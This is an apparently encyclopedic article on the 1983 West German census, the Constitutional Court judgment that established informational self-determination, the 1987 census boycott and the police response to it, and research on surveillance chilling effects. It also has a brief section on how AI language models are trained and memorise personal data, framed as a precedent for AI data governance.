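# The German census boycott and informational self-determination as precedents for AI data governance

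## The census of 1983, the protest against it and the law at the time

Informational self-determination is a right under the German constitution that lets people decide, in principle, who learns their personal data and what happens to it. Only a law can limit this right. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court recognised it on 15 December 1983 in a judgment on a planned national census. The government then redrafted the census law and held the count in 1987 despite an organised boycott. People have since cited both the judgment and the boycott in debates about computers and personal data, including the data that companies and governments feed into artificial intelligence.

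### What the census would have asked

West Germany had last counted its population in May 1970. By 1981 statisticians believed that the official figure was about a million too high, partly because local registers still listed people who had died or moved away. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (1981), in which parliament's interior committee recommended the census bill, an error of that size could lead to some 380,000 unneeded flats, at a cost of roughly 57 billion marks. The population figure also determined how many votes each Land (federal state) cast in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments.

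The Census Act of 25 March 1982 scheduled the census for 27 April 1983. Its questions, reprinted in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), covered name, address, telephone number, sex, date of birth, marital status, religious membership and nationality. They also covered main source of income, schooling and training, the employer's name and address, working hours, second jobs, and how people got to work and how long it took. Householders had to describe the size, fittings and heating of their home and, if they rented, give the monthly rent. Businesses had to report staff numbers and total wages. In prisons and other institutions, the census recorded whether a person was an inmate or a member of staff.

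Every adult had to answer, as did any minor who ran a household, and adults answered for the children and disabled people living with them. The Federal Statistics Act required true, complete and timely answers and allowed a fine of up to 10,000 marks for failing to give them. The maximum was about $4,150, according to *Census divides (and adds) West Germans*, a March 1983 report in The Christian Science Monitor. The official leaflet *Mikrozensus* (1985), written for households in a later survey, prints the clause on fines. The authorities could also call up any German between 18 and 65 as a census taker. According to Hamasuna, a researcher on official statistics, they had more than 20 million forms and almost 600,000 census takers ready.

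The Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, passed the census act unanimously on 4 March 1982, as the civil liberties association Humanistische Union records in *Einstweilige Anordnung gegen das Volkszählungsgesetz* (1983). Concerns about cost had delayed the bill. The interior committee dropped a count of land plots and most of the questions on buildings, which saved about 101 million marks and brought the cost down to 371 million.

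Nearly all the later trouble came from § 9, which set out who else could see the answers. Municipalities could compare basic details such as names and addresses with the civil register, their own record of residents, and correct the register. The statistical offices could pass individual records, without names, to federal and Land ministries for any of their lawful tasks, and to other bodies that those ministries chose. Municipalities could receive records without names for planning, and researchers could receive records without names or addresses. The act forbade officials to take measures against a person on the basis of the register comparison. The historian Larry Frohman, in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Archiv für Sozialgeschichte* (2012), doubts that this ban could have worked, since an official who learned from a form that somebody had registered falsely still had a duty to enforce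 the law. Munich offered its census takers a bounty, which Hamasuna puts at 2.50 marks for each unregistered German and 5 marks for each unregistered foreigner.

### From a unanimous vote to 400 boycott groups

The War Resisters' International, a pacifist group, made the first call for a boycott in September 1982, but few people took it up. Its members resented that the government demanded answers from everyone else while keeping the sites of nuclear missiles secret. The movement itself began in Hamburg, at a meeting about the personnel databases that employers were then introducing. A woman whom the authorities had summoned to work as a census taker brought up the census, and the group began discussing it.

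By early March 1983 the movement's coordinating office in Hamburg counted 400 boycott groups across the country. The Christian Science Monitor reported more than 300 at about the same time and *Der Spiegel* later reported 500, so the order of magnitude seems right. On 31 March the Greens, who had just entered the Bundestag, introduced a bill to repeal the act. In the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Aufhebung des Volkszählungsgesetzes 1983* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1983), they objected to the duty to answer and the potential for misuse, and feared a further step towards a surveillance state. They added that they did not oppose gathering information for planning as such.

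The unease went well beyond the Greens. In a survey for the interior ministry in autumn 1983, 45 per cent of respondents disagreed that everyone should fill in the form, and so did 30.7 per cent of those who supported the governing conservatives. (By then the Court had already halted the census, which may itself have hardened opinion.)

The 1970 census had asked for more information without meeting comparable protest, but computers had since changed how the answers could be used. Statisticians had tabulated the 1970 returns from punched cards, which they could analyse only in a few ways fixed beforehand. With the computers of 1983, they could call up any record and match it against others. Leaving out names gave little protection against such matching, because § 9 let ministries receive the address and date of birth, and an authority could look for the same details in a file of its own that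 included names. The paper forms also linked answers to names. The personal questions began on the back of the sheet that identified the head of the household, so nobody could separate the two until the offices destroyed the forms, which had taken ten years after the 1970 census.

Meanwhile, the police had come to want much more data. From the early 1970s the authorities checked the political loyalty of applicants for public jobs, and in 1972 the Federal Criminal Police opened INPOL, a computer system linking the files of the Land police forces. In 1977 left-wing terrorists kidnapped the industrialist Hanns Martin Schleyer, and a massive manhunt followed. Horst Herold, president of the Federal Criminal Police, complained in a 1980 interview that his officers could not properly exploit some 15 million criminal files, and said he wanted to analyse all "abnormal, deviant forms of behaviour in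 society" to prevent crime. Herold was a Social Democrat who hoped that knowing the social causes of crime would make repression less necessary. The boycotters quoted him constantly and treated his words as a threat. § 9 did not expressly stop the interior ministry from handing census records to his agency, although, as Frohman notes, the Bundestag had plainly not intended such transfers.

Opponents of the census also recalled how the Nazi state had registered the people it persecuted. The German journalists' union warned Hesse's interior minister that a central computer with data on 60 million citizens could give a dictatorship's political police a power the Gestapo had only dreamed of. One leaflet urged gay men to join the boycott and reminded them of the "pink lists" the police had once kept.

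### How far the Nazi parallel holds

Historians disagree about the protesters' comparison with Nazi censuses. Götz Aly and Karl-Heinz Roth wrote *Die restlose Erfassung* (1984, in English *The Nazi Census*) during the first boycott. They argued that techniques for registering the population had been central to Nazi racial policy, and that the census remained an instrument of social control in the hands of West German officials. Andreas Wirsching, in a 2006 history of the 1980s, found the protesters' parallels "occasionally plausible, but frequently inadequate". Historians also disagree about how much census data contributed to Nazi persecution. Gudrun Exner and Peter Schimany studied the 1939 census in Austria and concluded that its data had largely gone out of date before officials finished collating it, which limits the role it can have played in the persecution of Austrian Jews.

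Frohman thinks both camps are wrong to judge the boycott by how well the Nazi parallel fits. He accepts that the memory of Nazi rule shaped the protest, but argues that the talk of totalitarianism drew its force from computers and linked databases. He cites the protesters' own pamphlets, one of which reads as a direct reply to a passage by Herold. The pamphlets are good evidence of their writers' views but weaker evidence of the views of the many people who simply meant to leave the form blank. Still, Frohman's distinction matters to anyone who wants to use 1983 as a precedent, because an argument about linkable files does not depend on the Nazi comparison.

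### The law before the ruling

West Germany already had data protection laws when the boycott began. Hesse passed an act in 1970, and West German legislation developed from it, as Garnett notes in *Informational self-determination and the semantics of personality*. A federal act took effect in 1978 (poklaszlo's 2023 blog post, *The birth of informational self-determination*).

Much of the federal act's vocabulary is still in use. *Census Act, BVerfGE 65, 1* (2013), an English edition of the 1983 judgment by the civil liberties group freiheitsfoo, gives the federal act's definition of personal data as particular facts about someone's life or affairs, provided that the person's identity "is known or can be ascertained". A census record without a name could therefore still be personal data if somebody could work out whose it was. The federal act also required the body "controlling" the data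 to tell people on request what it stored about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, uses the word controller for the body that decides why and how to process personal data.

These rules did not fully cover the census. The federal act forbade staff to use data outside their lawful tasks, but it applied only where no more specific law did, and § 9 of the Census Act was a more specific law. A ministry that used census records as § 9 allowed would not have misused them. In 1983 Wilhelm Steinmüller, who had led an early official study of privacy law, helped to argue to the Court that with large computer systems, misuse was less of a problem than normal use.

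The objectors therefore had to rely on the constitution, where the leading precedent was a Constitutional Court decision of 16 July 1969. A Bavarian woman had refused to admit the interviewers of the microcensus, a sample survey of one per cent of the population, or to answer all of its 60 questions. The district office fined her 100 marks. The local court then asked the Constitutional Court whether the state could compel people to report their holiday trips.

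In *Mikrozensus* (1969), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) ruled that the state could require people to answer questions in a statistical survey, within limits. The state may not forcibly register and catalogue a person's whole personality, even in an anonymous survey, and it must leave everyone an "inner space" to which the outside world has no access. Questions about matters that are secret by nature can violate that space, but questions about conduct in the outside world generally do not, provided that the answers stay anonymous when statisticians evaluate them. The judges counted holiday trips as outside conduct because the state could have found out the destination, lodging and transport without asking, though with much more effort.

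The 1969 test considers how intimate each fact is on its own, so it misses what someone can learn by combining them. By that test, the 1983 form looked harmless. A landlord knows the rent, colleagues know the job, and neighbours can see who leaves for work by car. But date of birth, address, employer and working hours may together fit only one person in a town. Anyone who matches them to a tax or police file with the same entries then learns the person's name and everything else in that file. Spiros Simitis, Hesse's data protection commissioner, told the Court that even harmless census data, once combined, could produce dangers that the categories of 1969 could not describe.

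Matching also removed the secure anonymity on which the 1969 decision rested. The complainants invoked the ban on cataloguing the whole personality, which might have helped, but a form with 32 questions covers far less than a whole personality unless one counts the files to which officials could link the answers.

### Two complaints and a stay

The Court received 102 formal constitutional complaints against the census and 1,121 less formal petitions. It picked two complaints for a hearing on 12 April 1983. The Hamburg law partners Maja Stadler-Euler and Gisela Wild brought one. Stadler-Euler, a former leader of the city's liberals, had sat on the commission that reviewed the intelligence services' wiretaps. Gunther von Mirbach, vice-chair of the Young Conservatives in Lüneburg, who described himself as "certainly no opponent of the state", brought the other. The case that halted the census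 came from liberal and conservative circles that preferred the courts, while the Greens and the boycott groups were calling on people to refuse to take part.

Before turning to the Constitutional Court, complainants must normally wait for an official demand and contest it in an administrative court. The Court made an exception because the census takers were to hand out the forms from 18 April and collect them by early May, which left about two weeks to seek protection.

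On 13 April, two weeks before census day, the Court issued a temporary order. The judges compared the damage from two possible mistakes, declining to decide or predict whether the act was constitutional. If the count went ahead and the act later proved unconstitutional, the state would have violated the rights of everyone obliged to answer, most seriously where offices had already passed on records under § 9 and could not get them back. If the Court stopped the count and later upheld the act, the government could set a new date, though it would lose much of the roughly 100 million marks already spent.

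By that count, all eight judges voted to suspend § 9(1) to (4), but they split 5 to 3 on stopping the whole census. The majority reasoned that collecting and storing the answers might already breach basic rights "under the conditions of automated data processing", and that nobody could rule this out without a full examination. They also expected a census of doubtful legality to yield less reliable figures, as Humanistische Union's text of the order shows. The possibility of a breach was enough for a provisional order, but the majority did not find that collection alone violated rights. Because the order stopped the census, the boycott was never tested in 1983, and nobody knows how many sympathisers would have risked the fine.

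### How developers train an AI model, and what it keeps

The census would have produced a record for each person, kept in a known place, with an answer under each heading. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that computes with them. To train a model, developers gather an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and split it into short pieces. The program predicts each piece from the ones before it. A training procedure compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct piece more likely. Developers usually then train the model on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions.

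The finished model contains no searchable file of its training text. Its parameters mostly hold regularities of language and facts that appeared often. With a suitable prompt, the model can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially those that occurred many times in the training text, and it can do the same with facts about named people. This is called memorisation. A developer may also keep the collected text after training, as an ordinary store of data with whatever names and addresses it contains.

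An inference about a person is a conclusion about something the person did not disclose. A census record would have held the rent a tenant reported. Guessing from the tenant's rent, occupation and working hours that the tenant was in debt would be an inference. A tenant who sees the record can point out that the rent is wrong, but the guess may not exist until someone asks an AI system, and it may be different the next time. The system can also make the guess from a few lines the questioner has just typed about a person who never appeared in the training text. The company that trained the model and the one that asked the question may then each be a controller, for different uses of data.

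## What the 1983 ruling forbade, what it allowed and the test it set

In its judgment of 15 December 1983, the Court objected only to parts of the Census Act, though many people remember the judgment as striking down the census. The blog Adatvédelem mindenkinek (2023) wrote in a fortieth-anniversary post that the Court had ruled the Act unconstitutional. Frohman, in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's yearbook, writes on one page that the Court overturned the law and on the next that it objected to parts of it.

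The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the questions on people, homes and workplaces, and the duty to answer them or face a fine. Its list of upheld questions omits the one about inmates and staff of institutions. The court voided § 9(1) to (3), which covered correcting the civil register and passing individual records to ministries, municipalities and other bodies. It left § 9(4), on science, in force. It also told parliament to add rules on organising the count. That order probably helps to explain the misreading, because it meant the government could not go ahead with the census simply by deleting the three voided paragraphs.

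The judges in the 1983 census case accepted that the state may compel every adult to hand over personal data, even when it cannot yet specify the purposes. They objected to what officials could do with the records before anonymising them. Citing the ruling against large-scale data collection as such therefore misreads it.

The judges also dismissed three other objections. The question about religion did not violate freedom of faith, because the constitution lets the state ask about church membership in a statistical survey ordered by law. Questions about rooms and heating did not violate the inviolability of the home, which keeps officials and their listening devices out of people's rooms but does not stop officials from asking about the rooms. The census did not violate freedom of expression, because that right protects opinions and census answers are statements of fact. The remaining ground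 for the challenge was the general right of personality, which the Court derives from the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the free development of one's personality.

### How the judges reached the new right

The judges began with computers, which let an authority keep data indefinitely, retrieve it within seconds from any distance and combine it with other bodies' data. The authority can then assemble a personality profile, a partial or nearly complete picture of a person, who has no adequate way to check its accuracy or control its use. Older German law hardly covered this problem. Albers (2024) explains in *Zensus, Digitalisierung und Pfadänderungen im Datenschutz* that this law regulated what authorities decided and did, and treated what they knew as legally irrelevant.

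The judges also reasoned that people who do not know what others know about them may change how they behave. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends an assembly or joins a citizens' initiative may stay away, and so give up a constitutional right although nobody has forbidden anything. The judges counted this as a loss both to the person and to democracy, which depends on citizens' willingness to take part. On this reasoning, the uncertainty causes harm even if no official misuses a file or opens it. The judges therefore held that a legal order in which citizens can no longer tell "who knows what kind of personal information about them" is incompatible with the right to informational self-determination.

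The Court concluded that the right of personality must protect people against the unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of their data, and that people therefore have the authority, in principle, to decide whether their data is disclosed and how it is used. The Court had already implied in an earlier case, *Eppler*, that people decide for themselves how much of their personal life to reveal, and it did not present its 1983 conclusion as new.

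In its microcensus decision of 1969, the Court had sorted questions by how intimate they were. In 1983 it held that the kind of information alone cannot determine which data the right covers, because the significance of data depends on what the state wants it for and what the state can link it to. With automatic processing, "it can therefore no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant". Some facts are still more sensitive than others, but nobody can judge a fact harmless before knowing how it will be used. The time a person takes to get to work, for example, is trivial in a table of traffic flows but not in a file that lets an investigator look for people who pass a certain place at a certain hour.

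The judges ruled in the same passage that the right is not a kind of ownership, though readers sometimes take it for one. They wrote that the individual has no "absolute or unlimited control" over personal data, because information about a person is also a picture of social reality and does not belong to that person alone. A tenancy, for example, is a fact about both tenant and landlord. The judges relied on a formula the Court had used since a 1950s case on investment aid, according to which people under the constitution are bound to a community and are not isolated sovereigns. Unlike an owner, who can refuse a use for any reason or none, a holder of this right has to accept restrictions that serve an overriding public interest, provided that the state keeps to certain conditions.

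The judges added that they did not need to define the right exhaustively, because they were deciding only about cases in which the state demands personal data from citizens.

### The test as a procedure

The conditions work as a series of checks on the law that restricts the right:

1. Does the restriction serve a public interest that outweighs the individual's interest in keeping control?
2. Has parliament passed a statute for it, and is that statute itself constitutional? A ministry's own instructions are not enough.
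3. Can citizens see from the law when and how far it restricts their right? This is the requirement of legal clarity.
4. Is the measure suitable for its aim, is it necessary, and is the burden on people in reasonable proportion to what the public gains? These three questions make up proportionality.
5. Has parliament built in safeguards of organisation and procedure, such as duties to notify people, to tell them what an authority holds about them and to delete the data?
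6. Does an independent data protection officer supervise the processing?

A law that fails any one of these checks is invalid. The first four were familiar from other areas of German constitutional law. The judges put particular weight on the fifth and sixth because citizens cannot see what happens to their data inside a computer system. Protection therefore has to start before anyone notices a harm and sues.

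The judges' application of the checks to the questionnaire shows that they are less strict than their wording may suggest. On legal clarity, the judges did not require the act to spell out each purpose. Citizens had to be able to recognise what kind of information the state wanted, and the main purposes had to emerge from the act and its parliamentary papers read together.

To decide whether the census was necessary, the judges considered several milder alternatives. They found that voluntary samples, alone or combined with a full survey, still produced too many errors. Taking the data from existing registers would have required the state to build the means to combine everything its various offices held on each person, which was hardly a smaller intrusion. Collecting the forms like postal votes, with greater anonymity, was not generally a workable substitute either.

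The judges said this finding held only "at present", on the current state of knowledge. Before prescribing further surveys, parliament must examine whether better methods have made a full count excessive. The ruling is therefore poor authority for the claim that a full count of the population is always proportionate. It is also poor authority for any later scheme whose defenders cite 1983 instead of considering the alternatives available in their own day.

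### Two tracks: files on individuals and statistics

The test applies differently depending on why the state wants the data. If an authority needs data about particular people, for instance to tax them or pay them a benefit, the data must stay attached to their names. Parliament must then define the purposes precisely for each subject area, and the authority may collect only what it needs for them. It may not store such data for purposes that are undefined or to be defined later. The law must also protect the data against other uses, even when another authority asks for it under the general duty of German public bodies to assist one another. Lawyers call the core of these rules purpose limitation, which means that whoever holds the data may use it only for the purpose for which the state collected it.

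A census could not work under that rule, because it is useful partly for answering questions that nobody has asked yet. The judges thought that a state without census data would be unprepared for new developments in an industrial society. They therefore let the state collect and keep the data for many purposes, including unforeseen ones. The reason given in the Court's English translation is that strict purpose limitation "would not be feasible". The German headnote, which freiheitsfoo (2013) reproduces, is slightly stronger and says that such limitation cannot be demanded.

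In exchange, the judges set conditions for handling the data. The state may use statistical surveys only to help carry out public tasks. Parliament must consider whether a question could stigmatise people, for example as drug addicts or convicts, and whether an anonymous survey would work just as well. The statistical offices must treat every answer as confidential from the moment of collection. They must keep names, addresses and identification numbers apart from the answers and delete them as soon as possible, because these details serve only to organise the count. They must also anonymise the records early, so that nobody can re-identify a person with realistic effort, and guard against attempts to do so. Parliament must write these duties into law, and the state may compel people to answer only where they are in place.

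The judges gave a practical reason for these protections as well as a constitutional one. Statistics need truthful answers, and people who do not trust the statistical office will not give them. Frohman reports that in the interior ministry's survey of autumn 1983, half of the respondents opposed the census because they feared misuse of their information. The figure was 92 per cent among supporters of the Greens, but still 40 per cent among supporters of the governing conservatives. By this reasoning, the statistical offices would have to keep answers confidential to get accurate figures, even if the constitution did not require it.

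The judges held that the state may not compile comprehensive profiles from people's biographical and personal data, even when the data is statistical and anonymised. They found that the census did not produce such profiles, because the answers on housing, work and schooling showed only certain sides of a person's life and officials could not link them to the often more sensitive files of other authorities. The assessment would change, the judges wrote, if such links became possible, for instance through a uniform personal identifier, a single number for each resident that all authorities use. Administrative reformers had been asking for one since the 1970s, on the model of the car number plate. A January 1984 commentary published by the German accident insurers' association DGUV noted that the Court had confirmed the Bundestag legal affairs committee's earlier view of such a number.

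This part of the reasoning matters for later technology because it makes the lawfulness of collecting data depend on what other files exist and whether they are linked. A form that is lawful in a country whose authorities keep their files apart could be unlawful in one where a common identification number joins them. A lawyer who compares a new system with the 1983 census therefore has to compare the surrounding files too.

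The census did not yet meet the conditions on handling, and so the judges ordered changes:

- The authorities had to inform people in writing of their rights, for example that they could fill in a sheet of their own instead of sharing one with the household, and return it in a sealed envelope or by post. The form also had to mark voluntary items, such as the telephone number.
- Parliament could not leave the deletion of names and other identifying details entirely to the discretion of officials, and a data protection officer had to be able to supervise it.
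- Census takers were not to work close to their own homes, or where they had a conflict of interest.
- Parliament had to ensure that the printed questionnaire kept to the questions in the act.

### Running § 9 through the test

§ 9(1) let municipalities correct the civil register from census answers. It passed the first two checks, because an accurate register is a legitimate aim and parliament had passed a statute. It failed the third because registration offices had to pass their data on to other authorities, and nobody reading the Census Act could foresee which ones would use a census answer, or for what. The state would have collected the data under the loose rules for statistics and then used it to administer individuals without the precise purpose that this requires. The provision was also unsuitable because it combined statistical and administrative uses, which are generally incompatible.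 People who know that their answers will reach the registration office have a reason to answer falsely, which makes the statistics less accurate.

Parliament had seen the danger, but the judges thought that its ban on measures against individuals was not enough to make up for the mixing of purposes. They did not rule out every combination of statistics and administration. A law that uses data for both must meet the strict rules for files on individuals. It must also tell citizens plainly that their data will serve specified administrative tasks as well as statistics, and protect them against incriminating themselves.

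§ 9(2) allowed records to go to ministries and bodies they designated, some of them outside the public sector. The records had no names, and those for the designated bodies also left out religion and wage totals. But they still included addresses, so the judges saw little difficulty in working out whose record it was. The data was therefore still personal, and the law had to specify what recipients could do with it. It referred only to the lawful exercise of their functions, leaving unclear whether this meant only statistics or also administration. That ambiguity was enough to fail the requirement of legal clarity, whatever the ministries intended. § 9(5) did restrict recipients to the purpose for which they had obtained the records, but such a limit achieves little if the purpose can be any lawful task.

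The judges indicated that Parliament could have authorised the transfer of records that were not yet anonymous if it had done so expressly, limited the recipient to statistical processing and required the recipient to protect the records as well as the statistical offices do.

The judges struck down § 9(3) for the same reason as § 9(2). It did name the purposes for which municipalities could receive records (regional planning, surveying, municipal planning and environmental protection), but the judges found it unclear whether these meant only statistical work or also action towards individuals. The census asked how people heated their homes, so a town concerned with environmental protection might use the records to estimate how many flats in a district burn coal, which is statistics, but it might also send an inspector to one of those flats. The wording covered both uses.

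The court upheld § 9(4), which allowed transfers for scientific purposes to public officials and people of equivalent status, although "scientific purposes" is no more precise than "environmental protection". The records had to omit names and addresses, and recipients could have only as much data as they needed. The judges' main reason was that researchers are generally not interested in the individual person. A town hall, by contrast, may well have both an interest in a particular resident and power over them. This is the weakest point in the court's treatment of § 9, because the remaining details can sometimes identify a person even without an address. The provision's validity therefore depends less on the records being anonymous than on who receives them and for what purpose.

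### Whether fear of being recorded changes behaviour

The judges cited no study for their claim that people hold back when they cannot tell what others know about them. The ruling on § 9 does not depend on this claim, because paragraphs (1) to (3) failed the requirements of purpose and clarity. But the claim supports the right as a whole, and people apply it to new technology more readily than any other part of the judgment. Researchers now use the term "chilling effect" when people refrain from lawful behaviour because they fear the consequences of surveillance.

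Much of the early evidence comes from the summer of 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) studied 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, chosen from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He compared the level and trend of their monthly views before and after June 2013, using data from January 2012 to August 2014 that covered more than 81 million views. Average monthly views fell by about 19 per cent, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

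In a regression that allowed for the existing trend, the estimated immediate drop was over 30 per cent, or just under 25 per cent once Penney removed the article on Hamas, which had drawn heavy traffic during two wars in Gaza. Views of the whole English Wikipedia also fell by 15 per cent that June, about ten points less than the drop without the Hamas article. Views of articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and port authorities, fell by only 2 per cent.

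The sudden timing and the comparison groups make a chilling effect the most likely explanation of the drop. But readers were not randomly assigned to hear about the leaks, and page views do not show who stayed away or why. Views of one comparison group, articles on domestic security agencies, also fell by about 19 per cent in one version of the analysis. That fall was not statistically significant and shrank to 7 per cent after a correction for each month's figure depending on the last, while the fall for the most sensitive terrorism articles stayed at about 25 per cent.

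The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Views of the terrorism articles kept declining after June 2013 only in the analysis that excluded the Hamas article; with it included, the trend did not change significantly. Penney himself cites Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and use of the anonymous browser Tor after the leaks, which found that people's new caution "faded quickly".

An experiment can test cause more directly. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues recruited a representative sample of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland and analysed the answers of 827 of them. Over six weeks in autumn 2023, participants received 19 prompts, each with a short notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. Each prompt was randomised, with a 70 per cent chance of mentioning the tracking of people's data. For example,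 one version of an article reported a new abortion ban in US states, and the other reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used to enforce it. Participants did not know what the study was about.

After reading about tracking, the same people felt less comfortable sharing their opinion online, by 0.17 points on a scale of five. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the subject fell by 13 per cent, and the odds that they would disclose something personal by 23 per cent. These are small effects. They also seem to be mostly momentary, since people who happened to receive more of the tracking articles overall were not reliably more reserved than the others. (Only for searching was there a modest link.)

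The articles were assigned at random, so reading them did cause the drop in comfort. It is less certain that a feeling of being watched was the reason. Participants' sense of being watched rose only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of five, and an article about women deleting an app contains a concrete warning as well as a reminder of surveillance. Festic and colleagues also left out two of the 19 subjects because the articles on them had not raised the sense of being watched, which could bias the results towards an effect. But they point out that everyone in the sample already lived with constant tracking, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder. In follow-up discussions with 33 participants, some said that they censored themselves more in everyday life than in the study, because they trusted the university.

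Neither study measured political activity under state surveillance, which is what the judges had in mind. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, comes closer, though in a very different country. In November 2023 he surveyed 5,025 people in Kazakhstan, where the government had put down mass protests the year before and hundreds of people had died. One randomly chosen group read a reminder that the government could access information on their online activity, another read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and a third read neither. All three groups then answered three politically sensitive questions and a harmless one about long working hours.

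The reminder raised the share of people who preferred not to answer the sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points on average, and had no effect on the harmless question. The increase came mainly from the question of whether it is justified to take part in protests for political change. Without any message, 28.6 per cent declined to answer it, and the reminder added about four points. The effect was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who did not. Karpa thinks this suggests that people who followed foreign media knew better which subjects were dangerous, but he allows that the others may already have been declining to answer so often that a reminder could add little.

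The assurance of privacy made no measurable difference. That result bears on the judges' other claim about behaviour, that people will answer truthfully once they can trust the state to protect their data, but does not refute it. A promise of encryption differs from the statutory safeguards the Court required, and Kazakhs had little reason to believe such a promise because in 2019 their government had made people install a certificate that could decrypt their internet traffic.

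## What the 1987 boycott did and did not achieve

The Constitutional Court's order in 1983 had left the census boycott untested. On 25 May 1987 the government held a census under a new law, despite about 1,000 groups urging people not to take part. Estimates of the resistance range from under 1 per cent of the population to well over 10 per cent, mostly because they measure different things.

### How the new census differed from the old plan

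In its January 1985 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über eine Volks-, Berufs-, Gebäude-, Wohnungs- und Arbeitsstättenzählung*, the federal government still planned to hold the census in 1986. The cities again asked for freer use of individual records. According to Larry Frohman's history in the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's yearbook, the government seemed ready to agree but backed down when the data protection commissioners objected, because no party wanted to lose in court twice. The Bundestag passed the law in September 1985.

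The law reversed the flow of data between the census and the civil register. In 1983, municipalities had planned to correct the register using people's census answers, but the Court ruled this out. In 1987, the registration offices gave the census offices lists of residents with their addresses, month and year of birth, sex and nationality, so that census takers knew whom to look for. If a census office had established that a person existed but could not get an answer, it could fill in the basic details from the register.

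The Statistisches Bundesamt's *Volkszählung 1987* (1992), a review by the federal and Land statistical offices, describes the other changes. Municipalities had to keep their census offices separate from the rest of the town hall. As the Court had ordered, people could return their own forms by post, and census takers could not work near their own homes. The statistical offices had to store names and answers in separate rooms and destroy the forms within two weeks of establishing the Land's official population. Prisons and psychiatric clinics reported only numbers. Municipalities could receive individual records only within narrow limits, and only after their Land had passed a law on it.

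These rules made the census expensive. The authorities budgeted 715.7 million marks, almost twice the cost of the 1983 plan, and the municipalities spent well over their share. The statistical offices mainly blamed the sealed-off census offices and the unexpectedly large number of posted forms.

### Refusing or cheating

Civil liberties groups revived the movement at a meeting in December 1986. According to its own files, the movement had 1,000 groups by the end of April, but a handbook of the time lists 125 of them, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. The groups were independent of one another, and only the Greens, who had just won 8.3 per cent in a national election, had money and a nationwide organisation. Their members of parliament wore boycott buttons to the opening session and posed with a banner outside the building, for which the Bonn police fined them 8,400 marks.

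The movement never agreed on what a boycott was. On 26 April, 250 to 300 activists met and adopted the Greens' plan for people to take their forms to the movement's collection points. A large pile of forms was meant to prove that the census had failed and to encourage sympathisers who feared a fine. A group from Bochum objected that the plan turned local groups into couriers and left each refuser to face the authorities alone.

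In practice many Greens preferred what the movement called the *Schummellinie*, or cheating line, which meant delaying, sending queries and giving false answers plausible enough to pass the offices' checks. The Green politician Petra Kelly asked the Bonn census office 125 detailed questions so that she could decide whether to fill in her form. The Bundesregierung (1988) complained in its report to parliament on the census that replying to such letters had taken the offices a great deal of work.

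Refusal is visible, so the census office can fine people for it, but the public can also see how many people object. A plausible false answer carries little risk and may damage the statistics more, but it is a poor way to demonstrate opposition because nobody can count the people who lied. Critics within the movement also argued that people who gave false answers had accepted in principle that the state could demand the information.

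The boycott also raised the question of how a party in parliament could urge people to break a law that parliament had passed. The Social Democratic interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia wrote to the Greens that he could sympathise with individuals who refused, but that a party calling for obstruction was questioning majority rule. Some Greens replied that the census, like nuclear missiles, was a danger grave enough to justify resistance. The party's lawyers in the Bundestag rejected that argument. They accepted majority rule and argued that the boycotters were fighting for the constitution by seeking full recognition of informational self-determination.

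The lawyers' argument was better, but limited. Since the Court had accepted compulsory answers subject to safeguards, a boycotter could object that a particular office had broken the safeguards, but had little ground for rejecting the whole count. The Greens also showed no eagerness to challenge the law in court, the usual way to press a constitutional claim.

### Raids, fines and a police file

Calling for a boycott was an administrative offence, in the same legal category as parking violations, but the authorities treated it as a serious threat. In Rhineland-Palatinate, police carried out at least 150 raids on flats, offices and print shops. Officials across the country banned information stands, confiscated leaflets and tapped telephones, and by all accounts Social Democratic Länder were as severe as conservative ones. The federal prosecutor general, who normally handles terrorism and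 espionage cases, said that a fine of 10,000 marks would not be too high because the protest might lead to terrorist acts. Bremen's government voted in May not to hold the census, but the courts forced it to.

Some opponents turned to violence. A bomb went off at the registry office in Leverkusen, and an attack on the statistical office in Oberhausen failed. On 1 May police raided a boycott office in the Kreuzberg district of West Berlin, and a riot broke out that night at a street party nearby. The Los Angeles Times' *Opponents of W. German Census Riot in Berlin, Causing Heavy Damage* reported more than 100 people injured and 47 arrested. Frohman thinks the raid set off the riot but that the district's other social problems fuelled it.

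The police also kept records on boycotters. Ruth Leuze, the data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, inspected the records there, and the Humanistische Union's *»Auch Terroristen haben mit Kleinigkeiten angefangen«* (1988) summarises her findings. Its title, "Even terrorists started with small things", was the interior ministry's first response to her criticism. From mid-February the state's criminal police required every station to report calls for a boycott. They had about 130 reports by April and 653 by October. Officers reported people who spoke at meetings or applied to set up an information stand, and one report noted that most of the audience was strikingly well dressed. They even reported a Green speaker who had distanced himself from the boycott.

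The police entered 158 people in APIS, a national database for terrorism, treason and similar crimes against the state, 127 of them for the first time. The rules required evidence that the person had acted out of hostility to the state. The police stations left that part of the form blank, and an official at headquarters wrote "left-wing extremism" on every form. Some of those entered were only suspected of cutting the booklet number off their census form. That number linked a household's answers to the sheet with its names, so cutting it off was a crude way to make the answers anonymous. Leuze demanded that the ministry delete the 127 first entries. It refused, arguing among other things that these people had declined to talk to the police, who therefore could not establish that they were *not* hostile to the state.

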